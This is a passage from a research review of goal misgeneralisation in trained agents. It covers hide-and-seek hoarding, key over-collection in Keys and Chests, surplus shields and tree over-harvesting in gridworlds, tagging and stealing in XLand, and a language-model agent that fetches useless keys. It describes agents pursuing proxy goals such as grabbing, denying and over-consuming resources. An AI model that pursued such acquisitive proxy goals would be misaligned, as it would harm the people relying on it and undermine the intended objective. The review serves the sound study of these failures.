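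Baker and colleagues did not report how the agents behaved before retraining, and their procedure would have removed much of any habit. Before fine-tuning, they replaced the network's final layers, which turn its features into actions, with random ones. The agents kept most of a hider's perception and memory, so they might still recognise a ramp, but they lost the learned link between seeing the ramp and going to lock it. This is a sensible way to test whether features are reusable, but a habit in the behavioural sense used here would be largely gone before fine-tuning began. Replacing the layers also weakens the interference reading of the shelter result, since any old tendency would have had to survive in the remaining layers.

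The paper includes zero-shot tests, but only within hide-and-seek. They can show whether hiders cope with unfamiliar versions of the game, where locking boxes and ramps may still be useful.

Running an unchanged hider in one of the five tasks would be easy because OpenAI has released the tasks and some trained policies, but the result would need careful interpretation. The hide-and-seek policy receives no description of its current task, and every game it trained on had at least one seeker. It also sees only what is in front of it and not behind a wall, so a hider that locks up boxes in an apparently empty arena may be taking a sound precaution against a seeker out of view. A fairer test would keep a seeker in plain view but fix it permanently to the floor with its back turned, and would run long enough for a competent agent to respond to the difference.

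The fresh agent is also a poor baseline for such a test, because it lacks both the hider's competence and any habits the hider may have formed. A better baseline would be an agent that had played just as much hide-and-seek in arenas where nothing could be moved.

### Later hide-and-seek agents

Others have since reproduced the acquisitive behaviour, though mostly in simpler settings. *AutoDIME* (2022), a study of how to generate useful training environments automatically, used a smaller, single-room arena, and one of its runs went through the first four stages, up to the hiders' defence against ramps. It also tracked how far the ramp moved during the whole game and during the preparation phase alone, which is close to the direct measure that the five tasks lacked. OpenAI warns that such figures can be ambiguous because they do not show where an object went or why.

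Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023), in *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, gave the agents the ability to fly. After about 2.3 million steps, their hiders learned to drag objects into doors and windows and lock them there. The hiders were helped by reward shaping, which gave them a reward for each opening they closed, and by training through four levels of increasing difficulty. Hiders that trained without the levels only ran away. These results suggest that the original hoarding depended on very long training or on help from the designer.

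Neither study moved its agents on to other games. *Variational Automatic Curriculum Learning for Sparse-Reward Cooperative Multi-Agent Problems* (2021) reused one of the five tasks, lock and return, but trained agents on it from scratch and extended it to teams with several boxes. With two agents and two boxes, its training method succeeded about 97% of the time, while the other methods tested reached about 5% at best. So the task is hard to learn from scratch, at least in this form, and earlier training on another game could make a large difference.

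OpenAI expected clearer transfer once agents had to use their skills in a wider variety of environments. Later work supports this, at least for performance. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) trained agents with copies of themselves across many cooperative environments, and the agents could then work with new partners in environments they had never seen. Stooke and colleagues, whose XLand includes a version of hide and seek, fine-tuned their broadly trained agent for about 30 minutes on hand-written tasks. Its reward rose by an average of 340% over its zero-shot level, while an agent trained from scratch for the same time failed on most of the tasks. That advantage is far larger than the hide-and-seek agent's, but the two projects differed in many other ways, so variety may not be the whole reason.

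Training on varied games does not always help. *IPR-1* (2025) trained an agent built on a vision-language model on up to several hundred games and ran it unchanged on others. The researchers found benefits for differences in viewpoint but negative transfer for differences in physics, which they attributed to interference. They scored survival, exploration and reward, so an agent that collected useless objects along the way would not have stood out.

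*AgentGarten* (2026), the most recent return to the game, replaced the network trained from scratch with a pretrained model that writes short programs to control its character. After every round of five games, the model reviews what happened and adds lessons to a written "playbook" for the next round. Hiders were building shelters from panels by round 4, and seekers were carrying ramps to walls by round 10. The model had already read about forts and ladders and did not have to discover them through play, so its behavior is weak evidence about whether reward in a game creates a habit.

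The researchers ran the same procedure in four other worlds, including one where two dogs herd sheep and one where a wheel loader moves rocks, but they do not report giving those agents the hide-and-seek playbooks. Such a test would be unusually easy to interpret. If a hider's playbook included advice to secure every movable object first, and the loader agent began by blocking off rocks that nobody had asked it to move, a researcher could trace the behaviour to a particular line of text and delete that line to see whether the behaviour stopped.

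## Keys and Chests: agents that keep collecting keys they do not need

A maze game called Keys and Chests comes much closer than Baker and colleagues' hide-and-seek experiment to showing what a trained agent does with objects it no longer needs. Baker and colleagues altered their agents before retraining them, so their results cannot show this. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent in mazes where it could use every key, then ran it unchanged in mazes where half of the keys were useless. Their paper is an early version of the one Langosco and colleagues published in 2022.

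### A maze with too many keys

Koch and colleagues adapted the maze from Heist, one of the sixteen games that Cobbe and colleagues built. In the original game, the agent must open three colour-coded locks in a fixed order to steal a gem, according to *EnvGen* (2024), a study of training levels designed by a language model. The adapted version, which follows an idea that Matthew Barnett proposed in 2019, contains only keys and chests. The agent picks up a key by walking over it. If it reaches a chest while holding at least one key, the chest opens and one key disappears. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens but none for collecting keys.

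Every training maze had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent needed every key to play perfectly. Every test maze had twice as many keys as chests, and an agent that played perfectly would have taken one key per chest, plus any that lay on its way.

Koch and colleagues trained the agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated mazes. Its network received one picture at a time and had no memory of earlier ones. The keys it was carrying appeared as icons in the top right corner.

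In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Occasionally it headed for the icons of keys it already had and spent the rest of the episode trying to collect them, leaving one or more chests unopened. The agent collected more keys than it needed, even though fetching the extra ones delayed its reward.

The evidence is mostly descriptive. Koch and colleagues watched the agent and published videos, but they did not count the surplus keys or compare the agent with one that lacked the habit. An appendix plots the average return, which was much lower on the test mazes than on the training mazes. That gap is hard to interpret because collecting surplus keys should not lower the return by much.

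### What a spare key costs

Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who later rebuilt the game, give a formula for its return. If the agent opens *m* chests, at steps *s*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>2</sub> and so on, it earns

Σ<sub>*i*=1..*m*</sub> γ<sup>*s*<sub>*i*</sub> − 1</sup>.

In an invented maze consisting of one straight corridor, the agent starts on square 0. To its right are keys on squares 2 and 3 and chests on squares 5 and 8. To its left are two more keys, on squares −10 and −12. The agent needs only the two keys on the right, so its best route is to walk right and open the chests at steps 5 and 8.

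An agent that collects every key before opening the last chest would open the first chest at step 5, turn back, reach the farthest key at step 22, and reach the second chest at step 42. An agent that chased its inventory icons after opening the first chest would never open the second.

| Behaviour | First chest | Second chest | Return at γ = 0.999 | Return at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the two useful keys | Step 5 | Step 8 | 1.989 | 1.893 |
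| Fetches both spare keys before the last chest | Step 5 | Step 42 | 1.956 | 1.623 |
| Chases the icons after the first chest | Step 5 | Never | 0.996 | 0.961 |

Both research groups set γ to 0.999. At that value, the long trip for useless keys reduces the return by less than 2%, while leaving a chest unopened halves it. If the test mazes resembled this corridor, delay alone can't explain why the return was much lower. The agent must have left some chests unopened, or the test mazes must have had less reward available.

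The small loss of reward also makes the behaviour harder to classify. Goal misgeneralisation requires low reward, but, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, Langosco and colleagues never formally define what counts as low. An agent that fetches every spare key and still earns 98% of the possible return has an acquisitive habit, but it still does well at opening chests.

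Early collecting alone does not show a habit, however. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that gathering several keys before opening the next chest can be worthwhile if the short delay saves more steps later. In the corridor, the best route takes both nearby keys before opening anything. The clearest sign of a habit is an agent going out of its way to collect more keys than there are chests left to open.

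### Why keys became the target

Koch and colleagues argue that a network is more likely to learn a proxy goal when the proxy is simpler than the true goal, easier to predict, or "dense", meaning that the agent meets it often while the true reward is sparse. They describe key collecting as a subgoal that served the agent well in training, because chests were plentiful enough that it could concentrate on finding keys and visit chests now and then. They compare this kind of failure with the human taste for high-calorie food, which was useful in the ancestral environment and now often leads to obesity.

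The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, but a chest gives a reward only if the agent has a key to use up on it. At every point in training, the agent had therefore collected at least as many keys as rewards, and each reward came after a pickup. A closed chest was a much poorer sign of reward than a key, because half of the chests in a maze would stay shut however well the agent played.

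This explains how the tendency could form. In the toy model's terms, grabbing helped in every training task, so the agent had nothing to gain from learning when to stop.

### More levels or different levels

The agent had seen 100,000 mazes, but having so many did not help because they all had the same imbalance between keys and chests. Koch and colleagues found the same problem in CoinRun. They trained an agent on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the far right end, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. It usually ran past the coin to the end, competently avoiding enemies and obstacles on the way.

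The researchers then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. Even at 2%, or about 2,000 levels in a set of 100,000, agents missed the coin and ran to the end only about a third as often as when the coin was always in its usual place. Larger shares reduced these failures further. Agents also died or got stuck somewhat more often.

New arrangements of platforms and enemies teach an agent to run and jump reliably, which it needs whether it is heading for the coin or the wall. Training gives the agent a reason to prefer the coin only if some levels separate the coin from the wall.

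Raw counts can also be misleading in CoinRun. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the original training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a crude program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin was often in the way. A count of surplus keys would need a similar baseline.

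### How many key-rich mazes it takes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues asked how common key-rich mazes must be in training before the agent stops collecting keys it does not need. In their version, the agent is a mouse in a 13-by-13 grid with randomly placed walls. Most training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and a small share had 10 keys and 3 chests. The mouse can open at most three chests in either kind of maze, so the highest possible reward is similar. An episode ends when the mouse has opened three chests or after 128 steps.

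The researchers varied the share of key-rich mazes in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also trained some mice only on key-rich mazes and others only on mazes with few keys. Each mouse trained for 400 million steps and then played 256 key-rich mazes. Under ordinary sampling, which draws training mazes at random from the mixture, the mice did badly on this test until key-rich mazes made up about 10% of training. They still did well in mazes with few keys, so they had not simply failed to learn the game.

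To check that keys were the problem, the researchers also recorded how many keys each mouse carried on average over the whole test. A mouse with more than three keys has more than it can use. The trend in this average mirrored the trend in the score, which suggests that the low-scoring mice were busy collecting keys.

This measure comes closest to counting the habit directly in Keys and Chests, though it mixes the number of keys with how long the mouse carries them. A mouse trained only on key-rich mazes is a good comparison because it had the same network and the same amount of training but never needed to collect every key.

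Keys and Chests needed a larger share of corrective levels than CoinRun, perhaps because fetching spare keys may only delay the reward, while missing the coin loses all of it. This difference cannot be the whole explanation. In another of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' games, a mouse usually finds cheese in one corner of a maze. It can lose the whole reward by running to that corner when the cheese is elsewhere, yet ordinary sampling needed about 10% corrective levels there too.

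### Letting an adversary choose the mazes

A designer who doesn't know about the habit has no reason to make 10% of the mazes key-rich. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two adversaries that don't require the designer to know about it. Each searches for mazes with high regret, which is the gap between the best possible return and the mouse's actual return. Regret is high in mazes where collecting too many keys greatly lowers the mouse's return.

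The simpler adversary, called robust prioritized level replay, keeps a store of 4,096 mazes. In some rounds, it draws new mazes from the ordinary mixture and has the mouse play them only to estimate its regret. In others, the mouse trains on stored mazes. The adversary keeps the mazes with the highest regret and drops the rest. If 1 maze in 10,000 is key-rich, a random store would usually contain none, but the adversary can keep each one it finds and train the mouse on it repeatedly. A more elaborate adversary, ACCEL, also makes altered copies of stored mazes by moving walls, keys or chests, so one rare maze can lead to many similar ones.

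Both adversaries require the value of the best possible return. In one version of the experiment, a program calculated it exactly by trying every possible plan. In a key-rich maze, there are 720 ways to choose three of the ten keys in order, 6 orders in which to open the three chests, and 5 ways to interleave keys and chests so that the mouse never reaches a chest without a key. This gives 720 × 6 × 5 = 21,600 plans. With the exact best return, ACCEL was robust at every nonzero share of key-rich mazes that the researchers tested, down to 1 in 100,000.

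The best possible return can rarely be calculated in a larger game, so a more practical version uses the best return the mouse has achieved on that maze. With this version in Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than ordinary sampling, and the adversaries did not favour key-rich mazes.

Suppose the best possible return on a maze is 2.8, but the mouse spends most of its time collecting keys. It has never scored more than 1.0 there and now averages 0.9. Its true regret is 1.9, but its estimated regret is only 0.1, so the adversary treats the maze as nearly mastered and drops it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that chests are scarce in key-rich mazes, which makes a high score by luck unlikely. Over-collecting keys thus keeps the mouse from getting the higher score that would raise the regret estimate.

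The problem extends beyond this game. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) argues that current estimates of regret fail to identify challenging levels, and that larger environments make this worse. The paper proposes a different estimate, which outperformed the existing ones in its experiments.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried picking the mazes with the lowest scores, which requires no estimate of the best possible return. The resulting mice did badly in both kinds of maze because the adversary had filled its store with mazes where the mouse earned nothing and so had nothing to learn from.

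Regret also cannot help if the adversary never encounters a key-rich maze. When the training mixture contained none, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could turn a maze with few keys into one with many. Allowing that edit makes the search much easier, but the designer must already have thought to vary the ratio of keys to chests.

Armstrong and colleagues took another approach in CoinRun, using a proprietary algorithm from the company Aligned AI. The algorithm explored levels with randomly placed coins, without receiving any reward, and formed two hypotheses about the goal. A human used one bit of feedback to choose between them, and after some further training the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. This approach might suit cases where designers can obtain unfamiliar levels but not rewards for them. But because the agent trains on the new kind of level, the result is not a zero-shot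 test of the old habit.

### Do the agents value keys?

Koch and colleagues describe their agent's objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They offer this description as a useful way to predict what the agent does, without assuming that its network represents keys as valuable. The agent might have learned a simpler rule that would produce much the same behaviour, such as clearing the maze of keys before finishing the chests, or moving towards anything that looks like a key.

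Chasing inventory icons fits the last of these rules well. An agent that valued having keys would gain nothing by pursuing the ones it already had, unless it mistook the icons for more keys. But confusion over icons cannot fully explain the over-collection. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' version, the network receives carried and uncollected keys as separate layers of input, and the mice still appear to over-collect.

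The mice that trained only on key-rich mazes did badly when keys became scarce, although nothing in their training had encouraged them to collect every key. Perhaps they had learned to rely on a key always being nearby. If reversing the ratio of keys to chests hurts performance in both directions, some of the drop may come from learning routes that suit only one ratio, rather than from a particular attraction to keys.

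A single agent's preference can also be an accident of training. In another of Koch and colleagues' tests, an agent that had learned to find a yellow gem chose a yellow star over a red gem. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced this preference for colour in its first agent, but concluded from more than 1,000 agents that the choice was arbitrary and could change with only a different random seed. The preference for keys is probably less arbitrary, because keys were useful in training and Abdel Sadek and colleagues averaged their results over several seeds.

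A few more tests could help separate the explanations. Researchers could place a spare key increasingly far from the best route. An agent that weighs keys against chests should ignore the key beyond some distance, while one that always collects every key first should collect it at any distance. Barnett also suggested comparing the trained agent with two hand-coded agents, one that is best at collecting keys and another that is best at opening chests. For CoinRun, Koch and colleagues examined which parts of the image most affected the network's forecast of reward, and the end wall seemed to matter more than the coin. The same analysis could show whether the key agent's forecast rises as it approaches a key it cannot use.

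Keys and Chests is limited as evidence about unseen tasks mainly because its task hardly changes. The objects and rules stay the same, and only the ratio of keys to chests is new. Nobody tells the agent the goal either, so it has to infer what to do from past rewards, which never discouraged taking another key during training. The experiment therefore shows that a habit can persist in a familiar game after it stops being useful, but not whether the agent would collect keys in a different game or after an instruction to do something else.

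A language model may pick up useless items even when it has been given a goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, asked OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B to reach a goal square on a fully visible grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key in every run. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Of the moves that took it off the shortest route, 75% went towards the key. Chance could account for many of these, since about half of all moves on an open grid bring the agent closer to any given square.

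In another test, two equally short paths led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Its associations with keys probably come largely from text, where keys usually matter, so these results are weak evidence about habits that form through rewards in a game.

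## Shields and trees: collecting after the need has passed

In Keys and Chests, the researchers made the extra keys useless by changing the mazes. Shah and colleagues built two small gridworlds where the rules stay the same but the agent's own success changes what there is to gain. In one, the agent destroys the monsters that made shields worth having. In the other, it gets so good at chopping down trees that none are left.

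### Shields without monsters

The monster world is a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. The agent gains one point for each apple it collects. Monsters chase the agent, and it loses a point when one touches it without a shield. If the agent has a shield, the monster disappears and the agent loses one shield instead. The agent gets no points for picking up shields and can hold up to ten. It observes the whole grid and the number of shields it holds.

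Each monster has a 20% chance of moving twice in a turn, so the agent can't outrun it for long. A monster can also hit an unprotected agent repeatedly. In a sample episode, the agent lost four points in three steps before it picked up a shield, and on the next step it used the shield to destroy a monster. The best policy is to collect mainly shields while monsters remain and mainly apples once they are gone.

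Shah and colleagues trained some agents in episodes of 25 steps and others in episodes of 100 or 200 steps, then tested all of them in 200-step episodes without further training. Every agent trained for at least 3 billion steps, so the 25-step agents had as much practice as the others, but in shorter episodes. For each episode length, the researchers trained ten agents, discarded the best and the worst, and ran the other eight for 100 episodes each.

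Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so the 25-step agents had hardly ever seen a grid without them. In the longer test episodes, trained agents often destroyed all the monsters, so the 25-step agents spent much of the remaining time in an unfamiliar situation.

The 25-step agents kept collecting shields. Over the 200 steps, they averaged more shields and fewer apples than the 200-step agents. The 100-step and 200-step agents had almost identical averages, and once the monsters were gone, both picked up shields at about the rate of an agent moving at random. In notes accompanying their videos, Shah and colleagues describe the 25-step agent as collecting many extra shields, while the 100-step agent switched almost entirely to apples.

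This is better evidence of a habit than the videos of the key-collecting agents, because it includes a count over time and a suitable comparison. The 200-step agents had the same kind of network and also learned to collect shields, but they had practised in grids without monsters. Collecting a spare shield takes time the agent could spend collecting apples, so a cleared grid is an adverse task, though only mildly if the shield is nearby.

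The comparison shows the effect of never practising without monsters, but it does not show that the need for shields created the habit. Testing that would require a control agent trained in 25-step episodes with harmless monsters, so that it learned to collect apples but never needed protection.

### Whether the agent could tell

One possible explanation is that the 25-step agent did not detect that the monsters were gone. This information was available to the network, which receives a separate layer of input for each type of object, and the monster layer is empty in a cleared grid. But an empty monster layer was rare in training, so training may never have required the agent to respond to one.

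Shah and colleagues describe a spectrum of goals that would all have worked in training, from always preferring shields over apples to preferring them only while monsters are present. They place the 25-step agents in the middle because these agents shifted partly towards apples. But the published curves average over eight agents, so a middling result could also come from some agents switching completely and others barely switching.

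Dorn, Alex and Krueger found in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning* that agents in another simple environment generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, and that the agents' choice among these goals was often inexplicable.

The extra shields could also have been a precaution, since an agent that had rarely seen a cleared grid had little evidence that the grid would stay clear. This explanation becomes less convincing as the shields pile up, because the grid started with only five monsters and each shield destroys one. A stricter count would include only shields that an agent picked up when no monsters were left and it already held at least five shields.

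*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post about these experiments, points out that "collect exactly five shields, then apples" would also have worked in training, but the agents' behaviour looked more like a general tendency to collect both. The post suggests that training favours simple goals because they constrain fewer of the network's parameters, so more parameter settings produce them and training is more likely to find one. It proposes experiments to test this but does not run them.

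A commenter on the post suspected that the order in which an agent learns things matters more. Brown and Young found some support for this in their mazes. When the goal objects in two stages of training shared a colour or shape, the agent became much less attracted to the second object's new feature than it otherwise would have. Reversing the stages could change its final preferences considerably. By analogy, an agent that learns early to head for shields might be slower to learn when apples are better. Shah and colleagues did not test this in the monster world.

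### What a longer episode tests

Running an agent for longer is an appealing way to test for habits because the objects, rules and reward stay the same. The agent creates the new situation itself, so the researcher doesn't have to invent a task in which the habit is useless.

But longer episodes can make agents perform worse for other reasons. *Tape* (2026), a benchmark based on cellular automata (grids of cells that update by fixed rules), trained agents in episodes of 32 steps and tested them in episodes of 64. Each of the seven agents' success rates fell by about 4% to 6% of its original value under familiar rules, and by about 14% or 15% under new rules. Even in the shorter episodes, no agent succeeded more than about 8% of the time, so these results mostly concern agents that had barely learned the task.

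The shield agents do not appear to have become incompetent in this way. They kept collecting shields skilfully, and faster than an agent moving at random would have. But the test changed both the length of the episode and the presence of monsters. Running a 25-step agent for only 25 steps in a grid that starts with no monsters would separate their effects.

Training in 100-step episodes was enough to prevent the problem, even in test episodes twice as long. Up to three quarters of each training episode came after step 25, so these agents could get plenty of practice without monsters. With only three training lengths, the experiment can't show how little practice would have been enough. Shah and colleagues found something similar in CoinRun, where varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level taught agents to find it anywhere. But they warn that designers will struggle to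 anticipate every kind of variety an agent needs.

The 100-step agents had longer episodes from the start, so their results show how to prevent the habit, but not how quickly a 25-step agent would lose it with further training.

### Chopping down the last tree

The tree world shows what happens when an agent keeps learning after a habit becomes harmful. It is a 10-by-10 grid with at most ten trees, and the agent earns one point for each tree it chops down. There are no episodes, so nothing ever restores the grid to its starting state. When there are *n* trees and *n* is below ten, the chance that a new one appears on a given step is

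*r*(*n*) = max(10<sup>−6</sup>, 0.3 × log(1 + *n*) / log 11).

The chance of a new tree appearing on a given step is about 0.29 with nine trees standing, 0.17 with three, and 0.087 with one. A second tree therefore takes about 12 steps to appear on average, but with no trees left, the average wait is a million steps. Cutting a forest from nine trees to three slows regrowth by less than half, while chopping down the last tree nearly stops it.

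Sparing the last tree is worthwhile for any agent that cares much about the future. If we ignore walking time, an agent that always leaves one tree standing can harvest about 0.087 trees per step indefinitely. If γ is 0.99, that harvest is worth about 8.6 points, compared with one point for chopping down the last tree.

To measure the agent's readiness to chop, Shah and colleagues took copies of its policy at various points in training and ran each in 200-step tests. The tests started with between one and ten trees, and every felled tree was replaced at once. They then calculated the agent's "affinity" for trees:

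affinity = (agent's score − random agent's score) / (greedy agent's score − random agent's score).

An agent that chops no more than a random one has an affinity of 0, and one that chops as fast as the greedy agent has an affinity of 1. The researchers ran each copy 100 times for each number of trees. They describe four points in the training of one randomly chosen agent:

| Point | Readiness to chop | Trees |
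|---|---|---|
| A: start of training | Close to random | Usually ten |
| B: just after the first peak in reward | Well above random, even with one to three trees left | None left in most copies of the grid |
| C: start of recovery | Close to random with one to three trees left | Growing back |
| D: late in training | Close to random with up to six trees, then rises sharply from seven | Usually six to nine |

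The agent earned almost no reward for a long period between B and C. Up to the peak before B, it had been too clumsy to exhaust the trees, so getting better at chopping had always increased its reward. Training had given it little reason to distinguish between chopping quickly and chopping sustainably, and it kept chopping after it became skilled enough for the difference to matter.

The agent could recover partly because trees occasionally reappeared. A single policy was trained across 256 copies of the grid. Even if every copy was bare, a tree would appear in one of them about every 3,900 steps on average, giving the agent another chance to learn to leave it standing. In other runs, Shah and colleagues set the minimum chance of regrowth to zero. The agent again chopped down every tree and never recovered.

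*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* treats the 256 copies as a sign that the result is reproducible, but they are weak evidence because they all used the same policy. The researchers also saw the same pattern in runs with other random seeds, which is better evidence.

### Greed, ignorance or a lack of foresight

The tree world tests an acquisitive habit less directly than the monster world does, because every tree earns a point, including the last one, while a spare shield earns nothing. The agent's mistake was to take a reward now and lose larger ones later.

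One commenter on *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, a forum post by the researchers, described the agents' behavior in both gridworlds as a failure of capability. On this view, the shield agent had no chance to learn from the change, while the tree agent did learn but had to make the mistake once first. A more sophisticated agent might have foreseen the problem.

The objection is stronger for the trees. Before the first collapse, the agent had seen little or nothing of a bare grid, so it could hardly have learned how slowly trees return to a bare grid. But sparing a tree takes no special skill, and the untrained agent did so most of the time. The trained agent mainly lacked the ability to predict the consequences of chopping. An agent in a bare grid spends most of its time waiting for a tree, so the long delay before recovery does not show that the habit was especially hard to unlearn.

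The affinity tests also suggest that an agent can keep holding back after restraint stops being useful. In these tests, a new tree immediately replaced each felled one, so the best policy was to chop as fast as possible. The agent at point D still chopped little more than a random agent when there were six trees or fewer. It had learned restraint where trees grew back slowly, and it continued to hold back in these tests even though this only lowered its score. An agent that rarely chops also gets few chances to discover that the trees now return at once.

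An earlier harvesting game suggests that a collapse is not inevitable for a lone agent. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) trained agents to collect apples that grew back faster when more apples were nearby. Episodes lasted about 1,000 steps, and an area with no apples left stayed bare until the game restored them all at the end of the episode. A lone agent steadily improved and came close to the best sustainable policy. The regular resets probably helped, since overharvesting could spoil only one episode.

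Groups did worse. After about 900 episodes, the agents harvested so efficiently that they ran out of apples about halfway through each episode. At the lowest point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. The harvest began to recover after about 1,500 episodes, as they learned to use a beam that removed a rival from the game for 25 steps, which left fewer agents harvesting at any one time. When Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of twelve agents, it drove the others out of a small territory, harvested there sustainably and earned more than they did. Holding territory was useful in this game, and the researchers did not test whether the agent would still do it in a game where it was not useful.

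### How much tuning the examples needed

*More examples of goal misgeneralization* reports that the researchers designed the monster world to produce surplus shield collecting and had to adjust it "quite a bit" before the results were clear. At first, the agent ran away from the monsters instead of picking up shields, so they made the monsters faster. They originally meant the tree world to be a version of the monster world without resets, but the agent usually failed to learn even to collect shields, so they eventually removed the shields and kept a simpler task. The experiments therefore show that such behaviour is possible, but they provide little evidence of how often it would arise in games not designed to produce it, as the paper acknowledges.

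*Reproducing the tree gridworld for investigating goal misgeneralization* (2024) describes a student's attempt to repeat the tree experiment, which did not get far enough to test the result. The original researchers confirmed that they had not released code for this world, so the student rebuilt it from the written description, with more elaborate graphics, and trained an agent for about 100,000 steps using a different learning algorithm. The agent was still learning to chop at that point. The student estimated that a full attempt would take 30 hours on a rented graphics processor and cost about £45.

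## XLand: grabbing, tagging and holding ground in the hand-written tasks

The XLand agents, which Stooke and colleagues trained at DeepMind, receive their current goal as an input, whereas the agents that collected too many keys or shields had to work out their task from what they saw. After training on about 700,000 generated games, the XLand agents played 42 hand-written tasks that were kept out of training. Most of the paper's observations about taking, denying and holding come from watching them play these tasks and a few purpose-built games.

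### Tagging whoever holds the object

The paper describes an acquisitive habit most directly in its introduction. It mentions that an agent tags another player who is holding an object related to the agent's own goal, whatever that player intends to do with it, and lists this among behaviours that seemed "generally applicable, rather than optimal for any specific task".

Each XLand player carries one of two gadgets. The freeze gadget fixes an object in place for five seconds. The tagging gadget removes an object or a player from the world for three seconds, then returns it to where it began the episode. A tagged player may therefore have a long walk back to where it was tagged.

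An agent that can't see other players' goals can't tell whether a stranger carrying its sphere is a rival or a harmless player, so tagging both may be the best it can do, even though this looks like a habit of denial. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, so three seconds is about 22 steps. Suppose that tagging a rival saves 20 steps' worth of reward and tagging a harmless player wastes one, so that *b* is 20 and *c* is 1 in the earlier toy model. Tagging everyone who holds such an object then earns more reward on average than tagging no one, as long as more than 1 in 21 of them are rivals.

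A tagging habit would be easier to see where tagging does harm, as it can in two of the hand-written tasks. In Catch Em All, two players cooperate to gather five objects from across the world, and tagging a partner who is carrying one sends that partner back to the start. In Hold Up High, both players must hold the same yellow pyramid at once on the highest floor, which XLand allows, so an agent that tags the holder removes the player it needs. The agent earned some reward in both tasks, but the paper does not report whether it had the tagging gadget there or how often it interrupted its partner. The paper gives no count of tagging in other tasks either.

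The researchers also tested the agents on automatically generated games that they had kept out of training. Some of these reward the agent when the other player holds a certain object, so keeping objects from that player would hurt it there. The agents never scored in games of this kind. Stooke and colleagues say this is because an agent can't make another player pick something up, which is probably right. But if the other player happened to pick up the object, the agent would only have to leave that player alone, and an agent that tagged every holder would lose the reward.

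### What the 42 tasks reward

Stooke and colleagues describe each hand-written task in a line or two. Those descriptions are enough for a rough sorting by what earns reward:

| What earns reward | Number of tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Holding an object | 9 | Who Gets the Block, most of the rock-paper-scissors games |
| Moving objects to a place | 5 | Capture the Cube, XFootball |
| Standing on some ground without the rival there | 5 | King of the Hill, Ridge Fencing |
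| Keeping another player off a floor or away from objects | 4 | Keep Tagging, Tag Fiesta |
| Reaching something with objects as tools | 3 | Tool Use Climb |
| Keeping an object off a floor without holding it | 3 | Stop Rolling |
| Finding, seeing, hiding, leading another player or staying put | 11 | Find Cube, Stay Where You Spawn |
| Unclear from the description | 2 | Coop or Not |

The first four rows cover 23 tasks, more than half of the set, in which the goal rewards taking, holding, denying or occupying something. Success on these tasks shows that an agent can do these things, but not that it does them out of habit.

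King of the Hill is typical. The agent earns reward only while it is the sole player on the white floor at the top. Stooke and colleagues trained five generations of agents, with each new generation starting by imitating the best agent of the one before, and compared the final agents of the fourth and fifth generations. Both stayed at the top once they got there and pushed the other player away whenever it came near. This vigorous defence of territory is exactly what the goal rewards. If the agent were rewarded for standing on the hilltop whether or not the other player was there, pushing would be more than the goal required.

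Capture the Cube rewards a player for bringing the rival's cube back to its own cube. Both the fourth-generation agent and the later one could reach the rival's base and take the cube, but the fourth-generation agent often failed to find its way back or got tagged on the way. The later agent's advantage therefore came mostly from better navigation rather than a greater readiness to take things.

In a task called Solve AGI, the agent must put a black sphere on a red floor while a scripted player tries to take whatever the agent is holding. Picking up a useless cube could attract the other player for no benefit, or it could serve as a decoy. The paper does not describe what the agent did.

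XLand's version of hide and seek contrasts with OpenAI's, in which the hiders learned to lock up every box. Stooke and colleagues describe the final XLand hider as moving away from the seeker, often up a ramp and to the far side of a platform, so that the seeker had to go around. They don't mention any hoarding of objects. But the XLand hider could freeze an object for only five seconds, so hoarding would have been less useful to it.

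For most of the 42 tasks, the paper reports only a tick or a cross. A tick means the agent reached a rewarding state at least once, and 36 tasks have a tick. An agent could still get a tick if it picked up objects it didn't need along the way.

### Stealing the yellow sphere

The most suggestive example of taking comes from a version of rock-paper-scissors played with coloured spheres. A player earns reward for holding a sphere unless the rival holds the same one or the one that beats it. Purple beats yellow, black beats purple, and yellow beats black.

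In one of these tasks, the rival wants only the yellow sphere. The fourth-generation agent tended to pick up a sphere at random and earned nothing when it chose black. The fifth-generation agent stole the yellow sphere from its rival and kept it while the rival tried to get it back. Neither agent deliberately took the purple sphere, although doing so would also have won.

The purple object looks like the easier choice, because this rival had no interest in it and the agent could have held it uncontested. In a struggle over the yellow sphere, the agent earns no reward while both players are holding it. The final agent went for the object its rival had when a free one would have met its goal, as an agent with a habit of taking things from rivals would.

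Holding the yellow sphere did earn reward, however, so this is not surplus grabbing, and several ordinary explanations remain possible. The agent had no information that its rival would never seek the purple sphere. The purple sphere might have been out of view while the yellow one was visible. The agent might also have understood only part of the rule. Its goal rewards holding the yellow sphere while the rival does not hold it, and taking the sphere from the rival meets both conditions.

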